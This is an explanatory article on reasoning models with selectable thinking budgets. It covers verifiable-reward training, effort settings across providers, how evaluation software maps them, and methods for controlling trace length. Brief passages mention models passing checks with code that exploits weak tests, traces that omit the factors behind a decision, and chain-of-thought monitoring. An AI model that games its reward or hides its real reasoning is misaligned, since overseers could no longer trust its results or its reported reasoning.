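# Reasoning models with selectable thinking budgets: how they work, how to compare them, and what their visible reasoning shows

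## What a reasoning model is and what a thinking budget measures

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, commonly called a "reasoning trace" or "chain of thought", before it gives a final answer. Most current reasoning models also have a control for how much of this text to produce, which affects what an answer costs, how long it takes and often whether it is right. The word "reasoning" is a technical label for this kind of output and doesn't imply that the model reasons the way people do. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, compares it with the "neural" in "neural network".

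### Why written steps add computation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes this process in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models. The network turns every token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers to produce a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

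The stack has the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard. This puts a ceiling on how many steps the network can carry out one after another, each using the result of the last, before it commits to a token. Take the problem 23 × 47 − 19 × 31. A model that answers directly has to start writing "492" straight away, so both multiplications and the subtraction have to happen inside the stack. A model with a trace can first write something like this:

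> 23 × 47 = 23 × 40 + 23 × 7 = 920 + 161 = 1081. Then 19 × 31 = 589. So the result is 1081 − 589 = 492.

Each step is easy given the steps before it, because the network takes its own earlier output as input. By the time it reaches the answer, only one subtraction is left.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits how many serial steps it can compute, while T intermediate tokens raise that number to T. In the paper's experiments, transformers without intermediate steps either had to be extremely deep to solve three serial tasks or could not solve them at all. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it clearly helps on sequential problems if it grows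 in proportion to the input.

These results depend on conjectures in complexity theory that are widely believed but unproved. They also concern what a network with this architecture *could* compute, so a particular trained model might still write out plausible reasoning and get its answer some other way.

Google's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, uses the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 as a running example. The sample summary of a trace starts by factoring the left side, which already gives the answer, x = −2. It then uses the quadratic formula, completes the square, and substitutes −2 back into the equation. In a separate sample run on the same equation, the trace took up 886 of the 1,525 total tokens. Most of the reasoning on an easy problem can therefore be checking, so the length of a trace is at best a rough guide to how much reasoning the problem needed.

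According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The company bills them as output, even though developers cannot see them. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a 10,000-token trace adds 40 cents to a request.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Most reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scorer assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. For chatbots, the usual scorer had been a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a program that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

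This only works where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, the program can be a symbolic algebra tool or a proof checker. In coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a maths grader, used in its evaluations, that checks whether the boxed answer at the end of the model's response equals the reference answer.

Written out, training looks for model parameters θ that maximise

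$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where x is the question, y is the whole response (trace and answer), and v is the verifier's reward. The second term is a charge for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and β sets how heavy the charge is.

A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question with one another. The model writes G responses and the verifier assigns them rewards R₁ to R_G. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the algorithm then uses the average and spread of the group to work out how much better or worse each response did than its siblings:

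$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two out of eight attempts are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing.

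The verifier does not check the trace. But the trace is part of y, so training reinforces its tokens along with the answer's. A trace with a wrong step therefore receives the same reward as a clean one if the final answer is right. The formula also doesn't favour long or short reasoning for its own sake, unless the developer adds a length penalty, a term in the reward that depends on the length of the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one failure that a fixed checker leaves open, which is responses that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. This seems to understate the problem a little, since right answers reached through faulty reasoning also pass.

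The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a sparse signal to train its experimental model R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the company used only two kinds of reward, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. These were enough for the model to start writing explanations, backtracking and correcting its own errors. Raschka notes that DeepSeek also tried including the intermediate text in the training signal but found that it didn't help.

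R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the full R1 in more stages. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The second was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and the third was more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. The last was reinforcement learning that added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The usual statement that nobody grades the trace is therefore true of the correctness of its steps, but only roughly true of its style.

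The American labs also kept some of their training off the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, argues against training the chain of thought to comply with policies or please users, because the company wanted to use the chain of thought to monitor the model. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that the company did not apply its standard character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process, to avoid restricting what the model could write while working out an answer.

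### One long trace or many attempts

Inference compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used in training. A model can use more of it by producing a longer trace or by running several attempts side by side. Anthropic calls these serial and parallel test-time compute in its announcement.

Within a single trace, each step can build on everything before it. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on maths questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. Each doubling of the trace added about the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last.

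Parallel attempts cannot build on each other, and they require a method for choosing the final answer, such as a majority vote or a separate scoring model. OpenAI tested both on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The same 64-way vote raised GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's reasoning training, from 9% to 13%, still far below o1's score with a single attempt.

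How a model's answers are selected can matter as much as how many it generates. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points using a strategy to select its submissions, and would have averaged 156 if they had been picked at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without a selection strategy, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

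The two approaches also differ in cost and running time. Sixty-four traces of 10,000 tokens each add up to 640,000 billed tokens, but if they run in parallel, they can finish in about the time one takes.

In current products, turning up a single setting can lengthen the trace, multiply the number of traces, or both. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has an option called Ultra. Raschka describes it as using about the same effort as the top ordinary setting, with four subagents (additional instances of a model that each do part of the work) to finish faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.2, in a coding product at high effort levels, used subagents to review its own work, which its predecessor had not done on the same tasks.

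### Budgets, effort settings and hard caps

A thinking budget is the number of reasoning tokens a developer requests from a model. The minimum is 1,024 on the Claude models that accept a budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the budget as a target, not a strict cap, and the model may stop well before reaching it. Google's budget, for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, is a soft upper limit, which developers can set from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

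The budget therefore measures the permitted length of a text. It is only a loose measure of computation, since a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. It also does not measure whether the text is useful, as the repeated checks of x = −2 illustrate.

An effort setting is a named level, such as low, high or max, rather than a number. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude models, the setting applies to all output, so an agent at low effort reasons less and makes fewer, terser tool calls. The same name doesn't reliably mean the same thing on different models. Anthropic calibrated the five levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "medium" does not produce the same amount of thinking on both. The default level also varies by model, and is high on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Claude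 Opus 5.5.

The amount of reasoning also varies within a level. With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, the model determines for each request whether to write a trace and how long to make it. The effort setting influences that choice. Anthropic says that at low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at any given effort.

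The strict limit is a separate control that caps total output, counting the trace and the visible answer together. If the trace uses up the cap, the developer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

### From o1 to the settings of 2026

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, with charts in which accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. In December, it gave developers a "reasoning effort" parameter for o1, and in January 2025 it released o3-mini with low, medium and high effort. Token budgets came to market slightly later in 2025, when Anthropic introduced one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Google offered them on Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with details of how it had trained the model. The peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning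 in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September.

For a while, both kinds of control were in use. When Anthropic added effort levels to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advised developers to choose a level first and then a token budget. Anthropic has since deprecated token budgets on its 4.6 models, and its later models reject them. Google moved to named levels with Gemini 3. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 six settings: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, has five, and many of Google's Gemini 3 models have three or four. People still use "thinking budget" to mean any of these controls.

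A benchmark score now describes a model at a particular setting, so one model can have six scores on the same benchmark. Two testers who use different settings can publish different scores for the same model and both be right. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability by the high setting, and that gains above it are uneven and depend on the task.

The other question is how much a reader can learn about a model from its trace. Training rewarded the answer at the end of the trace, even though the trace reads like an explanation. When Anthropic first showed Claude's raw traces, it reported that models very often make decisions based on factors their traces don't mention.

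## How a chosen setting is turned into more or less reasoning

A developer asks a reasoning model for high effort by adding one word to the request. That word can pass through several pieces of software before it reaches the model, and each may translate it, drop it or reject the request. The model then writes its reasoning trace, which ends when the model produces an end-of-reasoning marker or when software cuts it off.

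### From the request to the model

Many published scores come from test software such as Inspect, which is maintained by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Inspect's documentation page *Reasoning* lists seven effort values that a tester can choose: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most models accept only some of them, so Inspect converts the tester's choice into a setting the model's provider accepts.

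The provider then has to pass the value to the model. Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, so Claude receives it along with the question. Claude learned during training to write more or less depending on the level, which no token counter enforces.

Providers can store the computation for the earlier part of a conversation so that they don't have to repeat it for each new message. With this design, changing the effort level during a long conversation can make the stored computation unusable if the level sits near the start of the prompt. For several recent Claude models, Anthropic lets developers avoid this by putting a new level in a later message, which leaves everything before it unchanged.

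### From token budgets to effort levels

UK AISI reports that Anthropic and Google have both deprecated token budgets in favour of levels, and Inspect raises an error if a tester passes a budget to Claude 4.7 or any later Claude model.

According to *Reasoning Tokens* by OpenRouter, a company that offers many providers' models through one service, Google accepts a token budget for Gemini 3 but converts it into a level internally. A developer who asks for 2,000 tokens therefore doesn't get precise control over how many the model uses. Google also publishes no token limits for the levels, and even "low" might use several hundred reasoning tokens, depending on the task.

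Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, presented the new levels as a simplification. This is reasonable, because a developer who sets a budget has to guess how much reasoning a question needs before seeing any work on it, whereas a level lets the amount vary from question to question. But developers can no longer estimate the likely cost from the setting and have to measure it on their own requests.

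### What the same label does on different models

A high setting does not guarantee that a model will reason. UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6's effort setting is a maximum, not a minimum, and that the model may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts it classes as easy. A test run labelled "high" can therefore include questions that the model answered directly, which can be identified from their token counts.

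"None" is even less dependable:

- OpenAI returns an error if a developer sends "none" to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or either GPT-6.2 model, because these models always reason.
- Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 always reason too, but Inspect handles "none" by leaving out the field that controls thinking. The run goes ahead with reasoning on.
- Gemini 3 Pro also keeps reasoning, and Inspect logs a warning.
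- In Mistral's *Adjustable*, a documentation page for Mistral Small, "none" means that the model thinks minimally and the response leaves out the trace.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 has no full off switch. Its lowest setting removes the reasoning before an answer but keeps short progress notes between tool calls.

Anyone comparing a model "with and without reasoning" should check that the second condition really had none.

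Developers who choose no level also get very different amounts of reasoning. The table gives examples from UK AISI's list of defaults.

| Default effort | Examples |
|---|---|
| none | Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral Small 4 |
| minimal | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| low | Grok 4.3 |
| medium | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| high | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| max | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 |

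Sources disagree about some of these defaults. UK AISI gives medium as the default for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Google lists high for the former and minimal for the latter. Google's list is for its enterprise cloud platform, so the defaults may differ between its services. UK AISI also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 selects its own effort when the developer sets none, while Anthropic gives its default as high. Defaults can also change between versions of a model, as they did from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by setting the level explicitly and publishing it with the score.

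Some services also merge levels. Mistral's models have only "high" and "none", so Inspect converts everything from "minimal" to "max" into "high". DeepSeek's models have "low", "high" and "max", but UK AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro currently runs "low" requests at "high". Inspect also converts "medium" to "high" for this model. If someone used Inspect to chart DeepSeek V4 Pro at "low", "medium" and "high", all three runs would therefore use the same setting, and any differences between them would be noise.

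The reasoning level can also depend on the software used to send the request. DeepSeek's service treats "xhigh" as high, but Inspect sends "max" when a tester chooses xhigh, so two people can choose the same level for the same model and get different ones without seeing an error. Anthropic says that if a developer switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, its service disables thinking for that request, also without returning an error.

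### Converting a label into a token budget

Some older models accept only a token budget, so software has to turn the label into a number. OpenRouter does this with a fraction of the request's cap on total output, max_tokens:

$$\text{budget} = \mathrm{clamp}(\text{max\_tokens} \times \text{ratio},\ 1{,}024,\ 128{,}000)$$

The clamp raises any result below 1,024 to that number and lowers any result above 128,000. Inspect uses fixed budgets instead for Claude 3.7 to 4.5 and for Gemini 2.5. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the two methods compare as follows:

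| Effort | OpenRouter's ratio | OpenRouter's budget | Left for the answer | Inspect's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 0.1 | 3,200 | 28,800 | 2,048 |
| low | 0.2 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 4,096 |
| medium | 0.5 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| high | 0.8 | 25,600 | 6,400 | 16,000 |
| xhigh | 0.95 | 30,400 | 1,600 | 32,000 |

OpenRouter clamps only very small or very large reasoning budgets. Low effort with a 4,000-token cap would give 800 tokens, which OpenRouter raises to 1,024. High effort with a 200,000-token cap would give 160,000, which it lowers to 128,000.

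Developers usually raise the output cap to stop long answers from being cut off. Under OpenRouter's formula, a higher cap also increases the reasoning budget at the same effort level. High effort with an 8,000-token cap allows 6,400 reasoning tokens, the same as low effort with a 32,000-token cap. The highest effort levels also leave little room for the answer. If a model used its whole xhigh budget in the example above, it would have 1,600 tokens left, which may be too few for a long program.

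The two methods happen to match at medium and high effort when the cap is 20,000 tokens. At other caps, "Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort" can describe two different tests, depending on the method.

### Pro modes

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a second control that selects standard or pro mode. OpenAI says pro mode does more model work on difficult tasks, which uses more tokens and takes longer. The effort level determines how much the model reasons within the chosen mode. On GPT-5.6, effort defaults to medium in both modes.

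OpenAI bills every token used to produce the final answer at the model's ordinary price, so a pro request costs more because it uses more tokens. Pro requests can take several minutes, so Inspect runs them in the background by default.

GPT-5.6 has six effort levels and two modes, which give up to twelve configurations, so "GPT-5.6 at high" is ambiguous unless the mode is also given. Other companies use the effort setting to control this kind of extra work. UK AISI notes that on one version of xAI's Grok 4.20, the effort level controls how many agents work together.

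### Controlling the trace during generation

The steps described so far all happen before the model starts writing. Whoever runs the model can also intervene while it is writing, by inserting text into the trace or changing the probabilities of the next token.

The crudest method is to stop the reasoning at a fixed length, which, unlike the cap on total output, leaves room for an answer. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) introduced a version called budget forcing. The software inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model must answer from the reasoning it has written so far. The paper also used the software to lengthen reasoning. When the model was about to end its reasoning too early, the software blocked the closing marker and added the word "Wait", so the model continued and often rechecked its work.

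*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a token budget can cut off a model's reasoning at a bad point. In one example, a model with a 1,000-token budget for a geometry problem is still working out coordinates when the software stops it partway through a number and asks for the answer.

Their alternative, budget guidance, makes short traces more likely instead of cutting long ones. A small additional network predicts how much reasoning would remain after each possible next token. The software then uses Bayes' rule to adjust the model's probabilities:

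$$p(y \mid c,\ L \le B) \;\propto\; p(y \mid c) \times \Pr(L \le B \mid c,\ y)$$

Here c is the question and the trace so far, y is a possible next token, L is the length of the reasoning still to come, and B is the remaining budget. The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the predicted chance of finishing within the budget if the model writes that token.

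Suppose a new paragraph could start with "Wait", with probability 0.6, or "So", with probability 0.4. The predictor estimates a 20% chance of finishing within the budget after "Wait" and an 80% chance after "So". Multiplying each opening's probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.12 and 0.32, or about 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling to add up to 1. "So" is now the more likely opening, although "Wait" is still possible.

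The predictor is a version of BERT, a small older language model. It takes the large model's internal activations for the latest token and outputs two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These define a probability curve (a Gamma distribution) over the logarithm of the remaining length. Li and colleagues trained the predictor on traces for 220,000 maths problems and left the large model unchanged. The software could adjust the probabilities at every token, but to save time it does so only at the start of each paragraph. This adds about 0.6% to the running time of a model with 7 billion parameters.

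The a budget can affect the style of reasoning, as in one question about the asymptotes of a function. With a budget of 300 tokens, the model factored the denominator, read off the asymptotes and finished in 260 tokens. With a budget of 600, it used 602 tokens, wrote "hmm" several times and double-checked its work. Both traces reached the right answer, 5.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 11 with its full reasoning, which averaged about 4,400 tokens. With traces of about 2,000 tokens, it solved 10 under budget guidance and 5 under budget forcing. It solved 7 when the software skipped the reasoning by inserting a sentence marking it as finished. So a truncated trace can be worse than none. A difference of two problems is weak evidence on its own, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern under tight budgets on MATH-500,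 a set of 500 problems.

Budget guidance beat budget forcing in all twelve pairings of three models with four maths benchmarks. The claim that it avoids significant losses compared with full reasoning is harder to accept, because Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME fell from 73.3% to 50.0% when its traces shrank to less than a third of their usual length. Budget guidance also controls length only approximately. At each budget tested on MATH-500, at least 75% of traces stayed within the limit, so up to a quarter may have exceeded it.

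Budget guidance requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal activations, while budget forcing and skipping the reasoning require only a way to insert text into the trace. All three methods therefore mainly suit a model's owner or someone running an open-weight model.

### Leaving the choice to the model or a router

A fixed thinking level wastes tokens if a developer's requests range from trivial to hard. With adaptive thinking, the model adjusts how much it thinks for each request. Anthropic describes Claude as always thinking at xhigh and max, almost always thinking at high, and sometimes skipping thinking on simple queries at medium. However, during an agent's run, Claude can skip thinking at any level when a request only involves processing the result of a tool call.

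The wording of a request can also affect this choice. Adding "Please think hard before responding" makes Claude more likely to reason about that message, and asking for a direct answer makes Claude less likely to do so. Asking for a direct answer is unreliable on some recent models. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Other designs move the choice of mode outside the main answer. A router is a classifier that assigns each question a mode before the model answers. Speculative switching starts the model in a fast mode and turns on full reasoning if the output shows signs of trouble.

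*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on six open-weight models and five benchmarks in maths, science and code. To let the model choose for itself, the study used a system prompt that asked for little or no reasoning on simple problems and thorough reasoning on complex ones. The router was the same model with its reasoning off or low, and it had at most 256 tokens to classify a problem's difficulty. One of the two speculative versions checked for 55 phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check", and the other checked for high entropy, meaning that the model's probability was spread over many possible next tokens.

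The table shows results without extra training and uses the entropy version of speculative switching. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in tokens, both compared with always reasoning fully.

| Model | Prompt | Router | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +1.4, +10% | +2.2, −7% | +2.3, +33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.7, −24% | +3.2, −13% | +4.9, +29% |
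| gpt-oss-20B | −3.5, −80% | −7.2, −54% | +0.4, +4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −5.2, −39% | −12.3, −45% | −7.6, −26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +7.3, +3% | +1.5, −16% | +8.4, +31% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +6.9, −17% | +3.9, −17% | +0.6, +16% |

(The published average accuracies for Qwen3.5-9B are ten points lower than the individual scores imply, for every method. The gaps between methods survive this error, so the differences are safer to use than the levels.)

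Prompting raised accuracy and used fewer tokens on only two of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5, although Ning and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. On gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, prompting saved many tokens but lowered accuracy. The router saved tokens on every model but lowered accuracy by 7 and 12 points on those same two. Speculative switching usually raised accuracy but used more tokens, except on Seed-OSS-36B, where it lowered accuracy and used fewer.

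The most likely explanation is that reasoning helped some models much more than others. Full reasoning beat the no-reasoning or lowest setting by about 12 points on gpt-oss-20B and by more than 24 on Seed-OSS-36B. On the other four models, it was less than 4 points ahead or was behind. Skipping some reasoning lowers scores little when the reasoning wasn't helping much, so a good result for an automatic switch may reflect how little full reasoning added as much as how well the switch chose when to use it.

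The code results for Qwen3.5-9B fit this reading. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model scored highest with no reasoning (35.9%), followed by 29.9% when the prompt let it choose and 21.6% with full reasoning. On competition maths and graduate-level science, the model did better when it could choose than with either fixed setting. It scored 80.0% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME when it could choose, against 70.0% with full reasoning and 53.3% with none, though the gap between the top two is only three problems.

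All of these tests used single questions. In an agent's run, wrongly skipping reasoning at one step can affect every later step, and HRBench doesn't measure that.

Ning and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on maths problems so that it would switch better. Compared with the untrained versions, token use fell by 65% for the router, 31% for prompting and 23% for speculative switching. Accuracy changed by only a point or two, so the training mostly taught the model when it could skip reasoning rather than how to reason better.

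## How models are trained to reason for longer or shorter on request

An effort level usually reaches a model as a few words in its prompt, so it only works well if the model has learned to connect those words with an amount of reasoning. Instructions alone seem to have little effect. *ORBIT* (2026) tested a separate prompt for each effort level on models not specially trained to follow them. Although the top prompt told the model that it had unlimited time and that its answer had to be perfect, output length varied only slightly between levels, and accuracy stayed close to the default with no consistent trend.

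The HRBench comparison fits this. Its prompt saved the most tokens on gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, two models trained to follow an effort level or a budget.

### Three published recipes

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. It trained them to support low, medium and high effort, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A developer picks a level by putting a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation). Higher levels make the average trace longer, and the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME rises from 56.3% at low to 95.8% at high. The card doesn't give a reward formula or describe the training examples for each level.

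For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models, using a different length penalty and context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once) for each of three reasoning modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. Think Max also adds an instruction to the start of the system prompt, which begins "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis.

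DeepSeek then merged its specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model (the student) writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those a specialist (the teacher) would have given at each point in that same response. Written out, training minimises

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the i-th teacher and w_i is that teacher's weight. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas a verifier gives it one number for the whole response.

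This recipe may also explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro runs "low" requests at "high", since DeepSeek lists no thinking mode below Think High.

For its next model, DeepSeek replaced the modes with a number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a line in the system prompt that gives an effort value b from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question at each of a few effort values, and the reward includes a length term:

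$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient k(b) sets the deduction per token, which falls as the effort value rises. If τ were 25, for example, the deduction per token at effort 100 would be about 14% of that at effort 50.

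Training compares each response only with other responses to the same question at the same effort level, so low-effort responses aren't penalized for being correct less often than high-effort ones.

The exponential is meant to make equal steps in effort produce roughly equal changes in length. Suppose each extra token raises the chance of solving a problem by a amount that shrinks exponentially, roughly a·e^(−ℓ/s), where s measures how slowly the benefit fades. Reasoning pays until the gain from one more token equals its price:

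$$a\,e^{-\ell/s} = \frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ell^* = \text{constant} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b-b_{\min})$$

With τ at 25, raising the effort by 25 points adds s tokens, which might be 2,000 on a problem where the benefit fades quickly and 16,000 where it fades slowly. Consistent with this, the average response grew by about 7,000 tokens between effort 25 and effort 100 on the 2026 AIME, and by 57,000 on MathArena Apex, a much harder set of maths problems.

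### Between the trained levels

DeepSeek's public service offers only three settings: low (50), high (75) and max (100). People who run the model themselves can choose any value, and DeepSeek reports that values it did not train on give lengths in between. But the paper doesn't list the trained values, so readers can't tell which points on its curves are for values the model wasn't trained on.

Raising effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times longer on each of eight reasoning benchmarks and increased average accuracy from 67.1% to 76.3%. Most of the gain came before the highest settings. DeepSeek found that settings from 60 to 80 reach most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for only marginal improvements.

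These figures don't fit a straight line very well. Responses at effort 25 use about 40% as many tokens as those at 100, so a straight line would put settings from 60 to 80 at roughly 68% to 84%, but the reported figure is below 50%. Response length seems to grow slowly over most of the scale and steeply near the top, so moving from "high" to "max" would add many more tokens than moving from "low" to "high". DeepSeek warns that measured averages may not follow its simplified derivation.

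The effort value also controls length more reliably than accuracy. DeepSeek's appendix gives results for two agent benchmarks, each run in three harnesses (the software that supplies an agent's prompts and tools). Token use rose with effort in all six combinations, but in most of them accuracy levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. The main text therefore overstates the result when it says that accuracy on software tasks improves monotonically.

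### Scoring only what fits

The simplest published reward rule has no explicit length penalty. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut each response off at L tokens before the verifier checks it:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{clip}(y, L) \text{ contains a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it ends at token 300 or token 1,999. An answer that ends at token 2,001 gets 0. The rule does not reward shortening a response that already fits within the limit.

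Hou and colleagues trained three models on 2,470 competition maths questions, with 16 attempts per question and a prompt stating the token limit. They either set the limit to 2,000 tokens from the start or lowered it in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. The table gives average accuracy and response length on four maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Straight to 2,000 | In stages to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
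| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

The model in the first row used two thirds fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. But it had previously only imitated DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so this was its first reinforcement learning, which probably raised its accuracy and hid some of the loss from shortening. The other two models had already been through reinforcement learning, and they lost 2.5 and 3.2 points with the staged limits. Staging the limits helped the small models but not QwQ-32B.

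The trained models also often overran the limit. After staged training, the first model averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH-500 and 5,631 on the harder AIME problems when tests allowed up to 32,768. Hou and colleagues take this as a good sign that the model can still think at length when needed.

Another possible explanation is that the rule teaches the model little about problems that take more reasoning than the limit allows. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem run past the limit, they all earn 0, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A limit that is much too tight would waste most of the hard questions in the training set, which is one reason to lower it gradually.

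ThinkPrune also produces a model that reasons more briefly but has no setting for adjusting the length. A developer who wants several settings needs some way to combine them. DeepSeek-V4's specialists, each with its own context window, may partly learn how long to reason in the same way, because a response that doesn't fit in the window can't earn a reward.

### Rewarding a requested length

A different rule puts the requested length in both the prompt and the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for n tokens" to each training question, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. For a response of length |y|, the reward is

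$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\bigl|\,n - |y|\,\bigr|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

If the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,400 tokens loses 0.12 for being 400 tokens off and earns 0.88. A wrong answer earns 0 even if it is exactly 1,000 tokens long. Because the target changes from question to question, the model has to learn to use the number in the prompt, and a single model covers the whole range of lengths.

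The value of α determines how heavily length counts relative to correctness. At 0.0003, missing the target by 3,333 tokens lowers the reward as much as being wrong. This rarely matters with targets below 4,000 tokens, although a correct 3,600-token answer to a request for 100 tokens would earn −0.05, less than a wrong answer of the right length. It would matter a lot with targets in the tens of thousands, so a developer would have to make α smaller or measure the length error as a fraction of the target.

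The more common problem is padding. A model that can solve a problem in 300 tokens still earns more by writing 3,000 if the prompt asks for 3,000. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that this version, L1-Exact, gives every problem the same budget regardless of difficulty. They trained it further into a second version, L1-Max, which treats the number as a soft maximum:

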